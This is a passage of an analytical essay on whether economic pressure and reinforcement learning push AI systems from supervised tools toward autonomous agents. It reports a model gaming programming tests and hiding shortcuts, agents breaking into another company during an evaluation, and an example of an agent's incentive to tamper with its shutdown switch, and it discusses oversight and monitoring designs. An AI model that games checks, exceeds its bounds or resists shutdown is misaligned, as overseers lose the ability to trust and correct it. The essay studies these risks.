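times faster. As *s* grows, the second term shrinks towards zero, so the gain can never exceed 1/*h*. If approval takes half the time (*h* = 0.5), the job can at most double in speed. If it takes a fifth (*h* = 0.2), the limit is a factor of five, however fast the AI becomes.

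Suppose a job takes 48 minutes of work and 12 minutes of approval. Dropping the approval would make the job 1.25 times faster, which few managers would think worth the risk. Now suppose AI cuts the work to 4.8 minutes. Approval then takes up 71% of the job's 16.8 minutes, and dropping it would make the job 3.5 times faster. The gain from removing the approver has grown only because the rest of the job got faster. This is the strongest part of Gwern's argument, since it implies that the pressure to drop approval will rise as AI becomes more capable.

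Gwern's example is high-frequency trading, in which programs compete to place orders first. If a human overseer accounts for half the delay in each decision, speeding up the program can at most double the speed of decisions, and a rival with no overseer will place its order first.

However, Amdahl's law describes how long a single job takes, and approval adds to that time only if the work has to wait for it. A firm with many jobs can hire more approvers, so that it pays more in wages instead of getting less done. It can also ask for approval less often. Spending a minute approving each of 100 steps adds 100 minutes, whereas spending five minutes on the plan and five on the finished result adds ten. Drexler (2019), in *Reframing Superintelligence*, separates participation in a process from guidance, which sets its objectives, and from monitoring, which lets people step in when something looks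 wrong. Only participation has to slow the process down. He made this point about research on basic AI technology, and warned that applications with direct effects on the world raise different concerns.

### When the approver becomes the weak point

An approver who catches enough mistakes is worth the delay. Gwern uses advanced chess, in which each player is a person working with a chess program, to show how this can change. At first, grandmasters chose most of the moves and used the program to catch tactical blunders. By the late 1990s and early 2000s, players below grandmaster level left most of the play to the program and won by choosing well among the moves it suggested. From about 2007, human mistakes increasingly decided games, some as trivial as a misplaced click. The human contribution has since shrunk largely to preparing openings before the game.

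This could have happened without the players getting worse. Suppose that an approver catches half of a program's bad moves but also replaces 2% of its good moves with bad ones. If 10% of the program's moves are bad, the approver corrects five moves in every 100 and spoils 1.8. If the program improves until only 2% of its moves are bad, the same approver corrects one and spoils almost two. The two effects cancel out when just under 4% of the program's moves are bad. Approvers may also lose their skill, as Gwern thinks drivers do when they follow satellite navigation.

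Chess suits this argument unusually well because everyone agrees on what counts as winning and a person can contribute only better moves. In most paid work, the customer also has to say what a good result would be, and a better planner doesn't remove that need. Drexler notes that in engineering design, finding out what people want is part of the job, so human oversight adds value to the product.

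Gwern also cites aviation, where human error causes most accidents, and says it is unclear whether human pilots make flights safer overall. Accident records can't be used to determine this, because they leave out the flights that pilots saved.

### The demand for systems that plan

*Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (Carlsmith, 2021) examines the incentives to build highly capable systems that make and carry out plans and understand the world well enough to see what they could do with more power. It gives three reasons to expect such systems.

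- Such systems would be useful. Selling a product or running a research programme means choosing actions for their outcomes, often in unfamiliar conditions with little room for trial and error.
- Training a general planner and then fine-tuning it may be the cheapest way to automate many tasks, especially those with little training data.
- Planning may develop in a system that developers trained for something else, such as predicting text, and they may be unable to tell that it has.

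Carlsmith counts all three as incentives. In his analogy, carpenters have an incentive to make flammable tables if flammable wood is the cheapest material, even though no customer wants a table that burns. He puts the most weight on usefulness, and says he would take substantial comfort from learning that other systems could do the same tasks just as well.

His list of opposing reasons is longer. Translation and many other tasks don't seem to require this kind of planning. Specialised systems may need less of it, and buyers may avoid systems they consider dangerous. He also thinks people have been poor at predicting which abilities a task requires. The self-driving cars of 2021, for example, had little of the broad understanding of their surroundings that one might have expected them to need.

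The usefulness of planning is a good reason to build AI systems that plan, but a weaker reason to let them plan without human approval. A manager could tell a system each morning what to do that day, and the system would never need to plan beyond it. Carlsmith himself notes that planning helps a system whose only output is a forecast or a design, which people can then accept or reject.

Carlsmith imagines automating a chief executive's planning with several separate systems. One proposes plans, another predicts their effect on earnings, a third predicts whether a panel of human judges would call them legal and ethical, and a fourth divides the chosen plan into tasks. People could do some of this work, including the oversight, but Carlsmith finds it plausible that they will be removed for efficiency as the other parts speed up. He adds that if a person's contribution doesn't meaningfully constrain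 the system, it may make no difference whether a person or a machine supplies it. For example, a person who approves every plan meets a requirement for human approval without constraining the system.

### Errors that compound

Unreliability is a reason to keep human approval. If an agent gets each step right 99% of the time, and its mistakes are independent, it completes a 100-step job without error with probability 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 37%. To raise that probability to 99%, the agent would have to get each step right about 99.99% of the time.

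Agents can check their work and try again, which makes them much more likely to complete a job. Suppose a check catches 90% of failed steps, never rejects a good one, and gives the agent one more attempt. A step now fails only if the check misses the mistake or the second attempt also fails, so the probability of failure is 0.01 × (0.1 + 0.9 × 0.01), or about 0.11%. The whole job then succeeds about 90% of the time. If the check catches only half of the failures, the job succeeds about 60% of the time.

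Retrying doesn't help if the agent makes the same mistake again. But a good check is still useful, because the agent can stop and ask a person. In this example the check would flag about one step in 100, so the person would review only that step rather than all 100. Many firms could accept that compromise, provided the check can catch mistakes the agent misses.

That condition is hard to meet when a similar model does the checking. Three independent checks that each catch 70% of errors would miss only 2.7%, but three identical checks would still miss 30%. *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026) describes a study in which 45 scientists assessed human and AI reviews of papers from the Nature family of journals. Two AI reviewers made the same criticism of the same part of a paper in 20.9% of comparisons, compared with 3.4% for two humans and 5.1% for an AI and a human. An AI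 therefore brought a different view to a human panel, and 81.8% of the points that only the AI reviewers raised were correct. A second AI added less to the first. Two good reviewers should both notice an obvious flaw, so agreement doesn't prove a shared blind spot, but it is a reason not to multiply the miss rates as though the checks were independent.

The length of a job also matters. METR, an organisation that tests AI systems, reports the length of task that a system completes at success rates of 50% and 80%, measured by how long the task takes a skilled human. It calls these lengths *time horizons*. Suppose a system completes half of all ten-hour tasks, and its risk of failure is the same in every minute of work. Its 80% horizon would be 10 × ln 0.8 / ln 0.5, or about 3.2 hours, and its 99% horizon would be under nine minutes. Real systems may not follow this curve, but for them too,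 the more reliability a customer requires, the shorter the job the customer can hand over.

A 50% success rate is useless for sending payments, but it can be acceptable if failures are harmless and easy to spot. The customer then runs the system again and needs two attempts on average.

### What checking costs and who pays for mistakes

A firm comparing the two options can put the trade-off into one inequality. Let *p* be the chance that an action is wrong, *c* the chance that a reviewer catches the mistake, *L* the loss that an uncaught mistake would cause the firm, and *r* the cost of the review, including delay. Reviewing the action pays when

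*p* × *c* × *L* > *r*.

Suppose an agent issues refunds and gets 1% of them wrong, while a reviewer catches 80% of the mistakes at a cost of $4 per refund. Review pays only if a mistake would cost more than $500. If the agent improves and gets only 0.1% wrong, the threshold rises to $5,000. A firm following this rule would drop human approval for small decisions first and then for larger ones as the system improved, but would keep it wherever a single mistake could ruin the firm.

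Liability affects *L* because a firm that must compensate everyone it harms will count the whole loss. If others bear some of the loss, the firm will count only part of it and drop approval too early. Legislators can also take the choice away by requiring a named person to sign. Gwern accepts that regulation, fear of rare disasters and the risk of many systems failing at once, such as a whole fleet of drones being hacked, may slow or stop the adoption of agents. Gwern replies that the economic pressure will always exist. That is probably true, but other considerations can outweigh it permanently.

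Gwern's example of Knight Capital, a trading firm whose faulty software lost it hundreds of millions of dollars in 2012, supports both sides. Gwern finds the failure unsurprising, since no firm in that business could stay profitable with many people in its decision loop. The losses also show how large *L* can be when a program acts faster than anyone can stop it.

The time needed for review varies just as widely. A computer can quickly run a program's tests or verify a formal proof, but judging a legal strategy may take a lawyer nearly as long as writing one. Neither case suits routine human approval, because a machine can do the quick checks and people under time pressure will tend to skimp on the slow ones.

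### Code review at one software company

*AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) studies a company facing this problem. In June 2025 the chief technology officer of a mid-sized business-software firm told its engineers to use AI to double their productivity within 12 months, measured by merged pull requests per engineer. A pull request is a proposed code change, which colleagues traditionally read before anyone merges it into the product. The researchers analysed 196,212 pull requests and tracked 802 developers from January 2024 to April 2026.

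Monthly output per active developer rose from 21.2 pull requests in early 2025 to 44.3 in April 2026. Some of that rise may have had other causes, so He and colleagues compared the change in each developer's output after adopting AI with the change over the same months among coworkers whose AI use stayed the same. Their preferred estimate is that AI, at the level of use in April 2026, multiplied a developer's output by about 1.46. They are more confident that AI raised output than they are about the size of the increase, because developers chose when to start using the tools and how much to use them.

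Reviewers could not keep pace, as the company-wide figures show.

| Measure | Before | By April 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Volume of pull requests | 1 | 3.1 |
| Number of people reviewing | 1 | 1.5 |
| Share with any human review | 89% | 68% |
| Share with a written human comment | About 39% | About 21% |
| Share with an automated AI review | About 19% | About 84% |

For every 100 pull requests in early 2025, 89 had a human review and 11 did not. By April 2026 those 100 had become 310, of which about 211 (68%) had a human review and about 99 did not. People were reviewing more pull requests than before, but the number without a human review had grown about ninefold. The median reviewer's approvals without comment also roughly doubled, while reviews with comments stayed at about three a month.

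As one would expect from Amdahl's law, review became the bottleneck when writing code became faster. Pull requests that the company labelled as AI-authored took about 20% longer to get from first human review to merging than comparable ones by the same developer in the same month. Late in the period, the company began to route some changes around this bottleneck through AI review and automatic approval.

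Code quality at the company did not obviously suffer. The share of pull requests that undid earlier changes fell slightly, and developers were no more likely to follow an AI-authored change with a bug fix than with a new feature. He and colleagues treat this only as evidence against a sudden drop in quality, because their measures miss outages, hidden defects and code that becomes harder to maintain. They also studied a single company with unlimited AI budgets and many new code repositories, so they regard its productivity gains as an upper bound for the industry. Software is also a favourable case for dropping approval, since tests are easy to run and engineers can usually undo a bad change, so a hospital could not infer much from these results.

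Academic publishing faces a similar imbalance. Kostakos (2026), in *Ignore the Writing*, argues that because AI produces papers faster than people can read them, AI will eventually both write and review them. This is a forecast in an opinion piece, and researchers who have tried AI reviews don't yet regard them as a replacement for human ones. In a pilot at the 2026 conference of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence, reported in *AI-Assisted Peer Review at Scale* (2026), 53.9% of survey respondents found the AI reviews useful. But 49.4% said the AI review had overlooked points a human would probably have caught, and only 13.8% said it had changed their view of the paper. Kostakos may still be right, because the software company relied on automated review without waiting for proof that it was as good as human review.

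### Strategic decisions

Drexler accepts that competition will push people to hand over *tactical* decisions, such as steering a vehicle, launching a defensive missile or placing a trade, but denies that it gives them much reason to hand over *strategic* ones. Strategic plans guide action over months or years, so their quality matters more than the speed of choosing them. A system that can make excellent decisions can also suggest excellent options and leave the choice to a person.

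Amdahl's law supports him here. If a company's directors take two days to choose a plan that lasts a year, their deliberation takes up about 0.5% of the time, and removing it would gain almost nothing. But if competition forced the company to choose a new plan every week, the same two days would take up 29% of the time, and a company without directors could move 1.4 times as fast.

Drexler replies that people in a hurry can choose quickly from a menu of good options, and that they can approve a strategy in advance that allows for very fast responses. His example is US nuclear strategy, which officials have revised over decades but which provides for an immediate counterstrike. He thinks surprises that require a large, unplanned change of strategy at superhuman speed will be rare.

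Richard Ngo (2019), in *Comments on Comprehensive AI Services*, whose title uses Drexler's name for his model, raises an objection that doesn't depend on speed. If a chief executive can no longer improve on one AI's strategic advice, or on how another AI carries it out, Ngo sees no reason for the company to keep the chief executive. He expects firms to combine their narrow systems into one that decides and acts, perhaps with an unbounded goal such as "maximise shareholder value". Ngo reports that Drexler agreed this would be dangerous and considered it more relevant than other threats.

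Drexler's 2019 report contains a partial answer. He expects senior decision-makers to keep their authority, because the risks of delegating grow and the benefits shrink as the decisions become more senior, unless people are very confident that the AI shares their preferences. But he makes an exception for leaders who are forced out by more powerful people who no longer trust them, and Ngo's chief executive could easily be one of these. The owners bear the cost of a poor chief executive and may not share the chief executive's attachment to the job. Even so, the owners would then be choosing the company's strategy, at least for as long as they took an interest in it.

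Drexler's argument is weaker on whether the remaining human choice would mean much. A quick human decision is easy to keep, but it may be quick because the person contributes so little. Someone who picks from a menu on instinct depends on whatever produced the menu. Drexler would not reward AI advisers for being persuasive, but he warns that developers competing for customers may end up favouring advice that is appealing but harmful.

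His claim holds best for decisions such as closing a factory or going to war, which are rare, do serious harm if they are wrong, stay valid for much longer than they take to make, and depend on what people value. It doesn't hold for decisions that have to be made by the thousand, even if each is trivial. People can make every strategic decision and still lose track of what their systems are doing. At the software company, a person set the strategic target, and the pressure to meet it changed who approved the code.

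The unbounded goal in Ngo's example needs a separate explanation. Replacing the chief executive with an AI would save a salary and some time, but the owners would save just as much if they gave the AI a one-year target and a fixed budget. The pressures from Amdahl's law and the wage bill favour letting an AI act freely, whether or not its goal ever ends.

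## What training for action does to ability and to goals

Gwern's second argument for agents is that a system able to choose what to compute, which data to gather and which tools to use will also answer questions better than one that isn't. If so, a customer who wants only answers would still have a reason to prefer an agent, and a developer trying to build the best possible tool would end up training it to act. Such training may also influence which goals a system pursues, an effect that savings in wages and time could not explain.

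### Choices that make a system more capable

Gwern uses "action" for almost any choice that a system makes about its own work, and sorts these choices into five levels.

| Level | Example of a choice | Where the choice takes effect |
|---|---|---|
| Computing an answer | An image classifier spends more steps on the ambiguous part of a photograph | Inside the program |
| Training | A program picks the examples it still gets wrong and skips the easy ones | On the developer's computers |
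| Gathering data | A classifier that has seen 99 dogs and one cat asks for more cats | With whoever supplies the data |
| Designing the network | One program tries out designs for another and keeps the best | On the developer's computers |
| Acting in an environment | AlphaGo plays games against itself | In a simulated game, or in the world |

A program that chooses its own data can learn from much less of it. Suppose a program must learn the dose at which a chemical becomes toxic, somewhere between 0 and 1 gram, and each laboratory test shows only whether one dose is toxic. If the laboratory picks doses at random, it needs on the order of 1,000 tests to locate the threshold to within a thousandth of a gram. If the program picks the doses, it can test the middle of the remaining range and halve it each time, so it needs only ten tests (2¹⁰ = 1,024). In problems like this, the number of tests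 falls from the order of 1/ε to the order of log(1/ε), where ε is the error the user will accept.

Learning by acting helps most when success is rare. Suppose a robot arm must make 20 correct movements in a row to grip an object, choosing from ten options each time. Random movements would succeed about once in 10²⁰ attempts, so a recording of them would almost certainly contain no successful grip to learn from. An arm that tries its best sequence so far, learns from the result and tries again can make progress.

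Recordings of experts are much better training data than recordings of random actions, but Gwern points out that experts avoid the worst mistakes, so a system that learns only from them gets no examples of how to recover from one. AlphaGo began by learning to predict moves in recorded human games, which made it about as strong as a professional. It became superhuman by playing against itself and exploring positions that did not appear in those records.

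Drexler and Gwern both cite some of the same experiments from 2015 and 2016, on systems that learned where to look in an image and on using reinforcement learning to design neural networks. Gwern uses them to argue that agency makes better tools, while Drexler argues that reinforcement learning need not produce an agent, since the product can be an image system or a network design.

They disagree more about what to call an agent than about the experiments. Apart from a request for data, most of the choices in the table change nothing outside the developer's computers. They support letting a system decide how to work, but give little support for letting it send money or edit a customer's files without approval. Even AlphaGo explored in a simulated game, and the finished program can display a move for a person to play.

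A small amount of choice may also bring most of the benefit. In one of Gwern's own examples, if each customer looks at two randomly chosen queues and joins the better one, the longest expected delay is far shorter than if everyone joins a queue at random. Comparing three or more queues adds relatively little. AI systems may not follow the same pattern, but the example gives a reason not to assume that more freedom always brings a proportionate gain in ability.

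### Can an agent always imitate a tool?

Gwern gives a short proof that the best agent is at least as capable as the best tool. An agent can behave exactly like a tool by only answering when actions don't help, and it can do better when they do. The behaviours open to an agent therefore include all those open to a tool, so the best agent's score cannot be lower than the best tool's.

This is correct, but it compares the best behaviour in each set, whereas a developer gets only the behaviour that training finds. Gwern therefore adds two conditions.

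- The agent needs enough data to learn when to stop acting. Suppose that searching the web lowers its accuracy on some kind of question from 81% to 80%. By the usual statistical standards, detecting that difference reliably takes about 25,000 trials with the search and another 25,000 without it. Until then, the agent may go on making its answers worse.
- The agent needs to work for long enough to recover the cost of exploring. If it makes 1,000 failed attempts at $5 each before it finds a method that saves $1 per job, it breaks even after 5,000 jobs. A firm with only 2,000 jobs would do better with the tool.

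The proof also leaves out the cost of building the system. Gwern concedes that agents are harder to build, can need much more computing power to train, and sometimes need more data. But he expects them to perform better eventually, and their lead to grow as computing power and data sets grow. That may well be right for a developer who spreads the cost over millions of customers.

The proof also leaves out harm. It ranks behaviours by a single score, and the behaviour with the highest average score may occasionally delete a customer's database. Developers can include such losses in the score only if they anticipate them.

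### From predicting text to reinforcement learning

For several years, language models looked like strong evidence against Gwern's argument, because they learned mainly by predicting text that people had written. Drexler remarked in 2023 that they had learned a lot about the human world with little or no learning through action. He found this somewhat reassuring, because a little reinforcement learning on a particular task seemed less hazardous to him than learning general skills by acting.

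Gwern replies that learning to imitate people is itself a kind of reinforcement learning from stored experience, and that GPT-3 could play the part of an agent after learning only to predict text. The first point relies on so broad a definition that hardly any modern system would still count as a tool, which would make the claim that agents beat tools nearly empty. The second point matters for the question of goals.

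OpenAI's programming experiments, described earlier, are better evidence for the view that choosing how to compute improves answers. Only about a quarter of the rating points that specialisation added to o1 came from more reinforcement learning. The rest came from a procedure that people designed in advance, in which the system generated and tested answers, then chose which to submit.

The next model, o3, learned some of those steps during training, so it made some choices that engineers had made for o1, much as Gwern's argument would predict. However, OpenAI changed more than the reinforcement learning between the two models, so it is unknown how much reinforcement learning contributed. Developers seldom publish experiments that vary only the reinforcement learning, so it is hard for outsiders to tell how much of the progress since then comes from training on long series of actions.

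Agents have also begun to make choices about training. In July 2025, two OpenAI researchers announced that they had used the company's latest agent to train a better version of itself, according to *Aren't AIs just tools?*, an online supplement to Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares's 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. The announcement was a boast rather than a measurement, but it describes the kind of work that Gwern expected systems to take over.

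On the whole, the argument about ability has held up well for systems that choose how to reason, check their work and call on other programs. It gives less reason to think they must also be free to affect the world outside the task. When o3 tests its own code on an isolated computer and hands the result to a programmer, it has most of the advantages these experiments measured.

### What a reward does

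In reinforcement learning, the training system runs copies of an agent, scores what they do and adjusts the agent's parameters accordingly. This procedure does not require the agent to value the score, or even to represent it. People often describe the trained agent as seeking reward, but Drexler thinks this description conflates the developer, the training system and the agent.

His evidence comes from the way researchers treat rewards. When DeepMind trained agents on several Atari games, the games kept score on different scales. Agents learned badly from the combined points because a game worth thousands of points would outweigh one worth 20. The researchers had to keep adjusting the rewards so that every game provided a useful signal at each stage of training. They also pooled experience from many copies of an agent, including exploratory moves that lowered one copy's score but helped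 the others learn. Since engineers rescale a reward whenever agents learn badly from it, that reward is unlikely to be something the agents value.

Drexler (2025) extends the argument to modern models in *Why AI Systems Don't Want Anything*. Every animal's ancestors survived long enough to reproduce, so evolution shaped all its abilities around survival and reproduction. Developers instead select parameters that do well on tasks, and a system's own survival isn't normally part of the objective. He points out that even a system trained to win a game has not been trained to want to play often, or at all. He expects "responsive agency" by default, in which a system applies its intelligence when someone gives it a task or a role.

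In *What Does AI Want?*, the philosopher Maarten Boudry similarly distinguishes the lasting drives of evolved creatures from the narrow, context-dependent targets of digital systems. He observes that a language model does nothing until someone prompts it.

These arguments show that a system trained with rewards need not be seeking rewards, but they don't establish what it does pursue. Training strengthens whatever earned the score, including methods the developer never intended. *If Anyone Builds It* quotes an example from Anthropic's system card for Claude 3.7 Sonnet, the document describing the company's tests of the model. The model sometimes passed programming tests by returning the expected values instead of solving the general problem, or by altering the tests. Users also reported that it hid such shortcuts in other files.

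Nobody programmed Claude to cheat, which counts against Boudry's claim that these systems want nothing "beyond what has been programmed into them". Claude's engineers and users asked for working code, but training evidently rewarded something slightly different, and the model learned to produce that. This happened within individual programming jobs, so it doesn't show that the model had a purpose of its own across jobs.

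Despite his title, Drexler accepts that goal-directed or even self-preserving behaviour can arise from reinforcement learning in an environment, from imitating people in the training text, from designs that maintain a goal, or from economic pressure on AI and companies. He calls this "contingent agency" because it depends on choices that developers could make differently. That makes it easier to avoid than a drive built into all intelligence, but this may not help much if competition leads most developers to make the same choices. OpenAI's results gave its competitors a strong reason to use more reinforcement learning.

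### Bounded tasks and the price of resources

Drexler also claims that a bounded task gives a system no reason to pursue open-ended instrumental goals, such as securing its own survival or gathering ever more resources. Those goals help an agent whose final goal concerns the future. Google's translation system of the time had no goal beyond translating the current sentence, and making it more intelligent would not have given it one. Long-term planning would only have wasted computing time, so a developer who trained the system to use less computing time would have trained it not to make such plans.

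He concludes that powerful optimisation can make a system safer. Engineers who optimise a design for one job remove whatever doesn't serve it, which is why a race car can't carry a busload of passengers. For optimisation to improve safety, the objective must have limits in space, time and scope, and the developer must penalise the system for the resources it uses and for its side effects.

The charges are essential for the reason Minsky's Riemann hypothesis example illustrated. In his report, Drexler recounts Minsky's chess version, in which a machine converts every resource it can reach into chess-playing machinery for the sake of one game.

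A simple scoring rule shows what the charges do:

score = value of the result − cost of resources − cost of side effects.

Suppose a correct answer is worth $100 and a system has a 98% chance of finding it. Extra computers would raise the chance to 99%, an increase worth $1 on average. If the computers cost $3, the system scores higher without them. If the developer leaves the computers' cost out of the score, the system scores higher with them, however small the improvement and even if the task ends in an hour.

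Side effects are harder to measure than computing time. A commenter on Stuart Armstrong's post *Tools want to become agents* imagined a machine with two modules whose owner asks it to solve a problem as cheaply as possible. The problem needs only one module, so the machine sells the other on eBay to reduce the cost. The owner will need that module the next day, but the machine's score doesn't account for future needs. In this example, a bounded task and a reason to economise don't prevent a harmful side effect.

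General-purpose models have also weakened the comparison with race cars. Drexler wrote that an efficient translation system would never plan a route for a vehicle, because the unused ability would waste resources. But a company that sells one model for both translation and route planning has good reason to keep both abilities. It can still optimise the model to finish each task quickly and cheaply, without wasted effort, but the model keeps the knowledge it would need for other plans.

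### Does finishing long tasks require wanting?

*Computers Don't Want* (Computational Complexity, 2025), a response to Yudkowsky and Soares's book, accepts that a crafty AI bent on destroying humanity could do so, but questions whether people should reason about AI as though it had preferences. Soares, posting as So8res, had already defended that reasoning in *Ability to solve long-horizon tasks correlates with wanting things* (2023). He argued that being able to complete long, difficult projects is more or less the same thing as behaving as though one wants something.

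Soares argues that a large engineering project will run into obstacles that nobody foresaw. A system that switched to a new target at every obstacle would never finish, so a system that does finish must keep returning to the same target. He calls this wanting "in the behaviorist sense", which describes what a system does and implies nothing about feelings. Nobody says that a blender wants to blend apples, but people might if it spat out oranges, crawled to the pantry and loaded itself with apples.

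He adds, with less argument, that the system's target need not be the one its developers trained it on. Human desires for food, warmth and admiration once served reproduction well, but people with the same desires later invented contraception. If training likewise produces a system that is good at removing obstacles but has a slightly wrong target, then anyone who tries to shut it down is another obstacle to reaching that target.

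Commenters on the post objected that he had switched between two meanings of "want". Suppose a user asks a language model which action would best advance a project, carries it out, reports what went wrong and asks again. Together, the user and model keep returning to the target, but the user can ask about a different project tomorrow and the model will help with that instead. Similarly, a chess program always works towards checkmate but does nothing to stop a person from tipping over the board. The arguments about danger depend on the model having a want that the operator can't see or can't change, and success at a long task doesn't prove that it has one.

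A defender of Soares can answer that someone has to keep running the model because no plan could cover every surprise. A project with ten decisions and ten possible outcomes at each would need a plan with 10¹⁰ branches. As projects grow, the person running the model contributes less, and firms will automate the queries. This is a good argument that the whole system will be persistent. But it doesn't show that the model itself has a lasting goal, since the project's target may be stored in a text file that the operator can edit.

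The way developers assign rewards could considerably affect what an AI learns to pursue. Suppose a developer wants an AI to carry out a six-month project. A reviewer could rate each hour of work by how well it seems to serve the project, which would teach the system to do work that reviewers approve of. Alternatively, the developer could reward only the final result, which would teach the system to do whatever brings results, possibly including getting around the reviewers. Hourly ratings may produce worse work, because reviewers misjudge what will help. But they give about 1,000 scores over the six months, while rewarding only the result gives one. Shorter, more bounded feedback is therefore a less expensive way to train systems for very long projects. For a programming job of a few hours, an automatic test of the result is inexpensive, so developers have more reason to reward the result.

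*Precursors, Proxies, and Predictive Models for Long-Horizon Tasks* offers some early evidence on the link with persistence. Its researchers suspected that persistence, dexterity and adaptability underlie success at long tasks. They built small, automatically generated tests aimed at these qualities and compared the results with scores on SWE-bench, which measures how well systems fix real software faults. A simple adaptability test based on developmental psychology correlated at 0.95 with SWE-bench, and three other tests correlated above 0.8.

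A correlation of 0.95 means that one score statistically accounts for about 90% of the variation in the other. The researchers call their results preliminary, and better models tend to do better at everything, so scores on two tests can rise together without either ability causing the other. The finding fits the first half of Soares's argument, that long tasks require systems that adapt to obstacles, but it isn't evidence about whether such systems would resist being given a new target.

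METR's estimates of the 50% time horizon rose from 3.5 minutes for GPT-4 in 2023 to at least 16 hours for Claude Mythos Preview in 2026. Systems that can work for that long must overcome many obstacles, so they want things in the behaviourist sense far more than GPT-4 did. But their commercial value depends on their dropping one job and taking up another when a customer asks. Developers therefore have equally strong reasons to train systems to persist within a job and not to persist beyond it.

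### The planner that recommends an agent

In *Tools want to become agents*, Armstrong considers a tool that has to find the best plan for some goal, using only the resources its owner controls. Those resources include the tool itself, which may be cleverer than anything else the owner has. He argues that for almost any goal, the best plan would therefore be to turn the tool into an agent with that goal. This step might not be explicit in the plan, which could instead recommend copying the software into another system, or arrange for people to consult the tool constantly and always follow its advice. The argument doesn't depend on long experience or on rewards.

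One commenter replied that a user could tell the tool to do some finite task and stop. The commenter argued that a tool told to make a million paperclips and stop would not create an agent that kept making them forever, because that would disobey the instruction. Armstrong answered that "suggest a plan and stop" ends only the tool's own work and does not limit the effects of the plan it suggests.

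Both points are right. The user can limit the plan as well as the planning, by asking for a plan in which everything stops after a million paperclips. The agent in the best plan would then have a bounded goal too. It might still do damage before it stopped, which is why Armstrong said the hard problem was limiting an AI's impact.

The argument also assumes that the tool knows what it could do as an agent, and that its scoring method doesn't penalise plans in which the owner loses control. Armstrong said the real question was how far his simple example would apply to realistic systems. He also suggested that a tool might be motivated to hide such a plan, depending on how its programmers had set its preferences. For that to happen, the tool would need a preference about whether people adopt its plans, which a tool that merely ranks plans would lack.

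Under those assumptions, a firm that asks a capable chatbot how to process 10,000 invoices might reasonably be advised to give an AI agent access to its accounts. The advice may be correct, so the chatbot needs no hidden purpose to give it. Armstrong has therefore found another way that people come to give AI systems more freedom to act. Whether the resulting agent has an endless goal depends on what its owner wanted. Processing a batch of invoices ends, but asking for the plan that would maximise profit for ever would lead to the general optimiser that worried Bostrom.

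### Goals within a task and goals beyond it

When an agent searches for a missing file so that it can fix a program, finding the file is a subgoal that no longer matters once the program works. By contrast, a goal that outlasts the task would lead the agent to sacrifice something in one job for the sake of a later one.

Since an ordinary model's parameters don't change between jobs, a goal can carry over in only a few ways. The operator's software may give the model the same goal again, the agent may leave notes that it reads next time, or training may have given the model a tendency that reappears whenever it runs. Claude's habit of gaming tests was probably such a tendency. A recurring tendency isn't necessarily a long-term plan, since a model can repeat a behaviour in every job without using one job to prepare for the next.

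Subgoals can still cause serious harm. In July 2026, OpenAI agents taking part in a cybersecurity evaluation broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) concluded that the agents seemed mainly to be trying to understand how the evaluation's scorer worked.

An evaluation is a bounded task, with a defined result and an end, but the agents still treated another company's systems as a means to that result. Drexler is therefore right about bounded tasks only if something outside the agent enforces the bounds, or if training has penalised crossing them heavily enough. The intrusion is only weak evidence of lasting goals, because learning how a scorer works is useful for the evaluation itself. Researchers looking for a lasting goal would have to give the same model unrelated tasks under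 different instructions and check whether it made sacrifices that all served the same later goal.

The distinction is also less reassuring for longer tasks. In the earlier example, operators had a 1% chance of switching off a running agent each night, and tampering with the switch halved that risk. For a three-night task, tampering raised the agent's chance of finishing by only about 1.5 percentage points. For a 90-night task, it would raise that chance from about 40% (0.99⁹⁰) to about 64% (0.995⁹⁰). The longer task is still bounded, but it gives the agent a substantial reason to resist being switched off.

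Developers can remove most of the agent's reason to tamper with the switch without shortening the task. The calculation assumes that switching off the agent destroys all its work. If the operator saves the work each day and restarts the agent the next morning, the agent loses one night at each shutdown and can expect to lose about one night over the whole project. Tampering with the switch would then reduce that expected loss by half a night.

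## Whether a system of services behaves like one agent

A collection of AI services might pursue a lasting goal even if every service finishes its job and stops. Similarly, a company can pursue profit for a century although its employees work on limited jobs and eventually leave. Drexler's model therefore requires both that the services be bounded and that their arrangement keep the whole from acting as a general optimiser.

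In *Comments on Comprehensive AI Services*, Ngo summed up his doubts by arguing that it is harder to ensure that more powerful services are individually safe, but harder to combine less powerful ones into a system that can compete with a unified agent. Drexler argues that a system of rational agents need not behave like one rational agent. He is right, but that is little help if customers leave safely divided systems for unified ones.

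### Why services may be hard to combine

Many tasks are hard to split between services. While writing his critique, Ngo had to keep an overall impression of Drexler's ideas in mind. This impression drew on conversations, essays and background knowledge, and it changed as he wrote. He could not see how one service would understand the ideas while another wrote the essay. Language models have weakened this example, since one broad model can now write the whole essay as a single bounded task. The difficulty remains for any project too large for one model to process as a whole.

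Ngo accepted that an advanced AI might have separate parts, but he expected a system to be uncompetitive if people had to specify, or even understand, what each part did and how the parts exchanged information. By 2019, systems trained end to end, with every stage adjusted at once, were already outperforming systems whose stages people had designed. Yet Drexler's model needs each service to do a specific, known task. Without that requirement, Ngo remarked, one could call each lobe of the human brain a service, and the combination would still be unsafe in all the standard ways.

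The services also need an *orchestrator*, a component that splits a task, assigns the parts to other components and combines their results. To handle unfamiliar projects, it would need a broad understanding of the world. It would also have to carry out and monitor complex plans, so its developers might have to train it on very long tasks. Ngo agreed that developers could train many services to focus only on their current task, but he was much less sure that they could train the orchestrator this way.

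Suppose a firm asks an orchestrator to build and run a factory. One service finds land, another applies for permits, and a third hires contractors. Each finishes within weeks, while the orchestrator works for years and sees everything. If training has made it tend to prevent interruptions, it could have the land service buy spare land and the hiring service hire guards, and both jobs would look ordinary. The orchestrator could use the services' dangerous abilities, so it would not need its own.

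One answer is to divide the orchestrator as well. Ngo guessed that Drexler would say this, and noted that their real disagreement would then be about how well the divided system could compete.

### The open agency

In 2023 Drexler described such a division, which he called an *open agency*. It follows the way people already organise large projects:

1. Several generative models receive the goal as a prompt and propose competing plans.
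2. Other models criticise and compare the plans, and people use their evaluations to choose one.
3. Task-focused agents carry out the plan in small steps, each with a schedule and a budget.
4. Independent monitors evaluate the results, which guide revisions to the plan.

In the factory example, the models that planned the project would not control the money, and the agents that spent it could not change the plan. Drexler thought a single agent could suit board games and driving, where one person makes fast decisions. He recommended open agencies for jobs such as building a factory or developing a drug, which combine many skills over a long time.

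His model describes roles, not the systems that fill them, so highly capable models could fill any or all of them. This avoids the second half of Ngo's dilemma, because nobody has to build a competitive system out of weak parts. But it worsens the first half, because every part may be too powerful for anyone to guarantee its safety.

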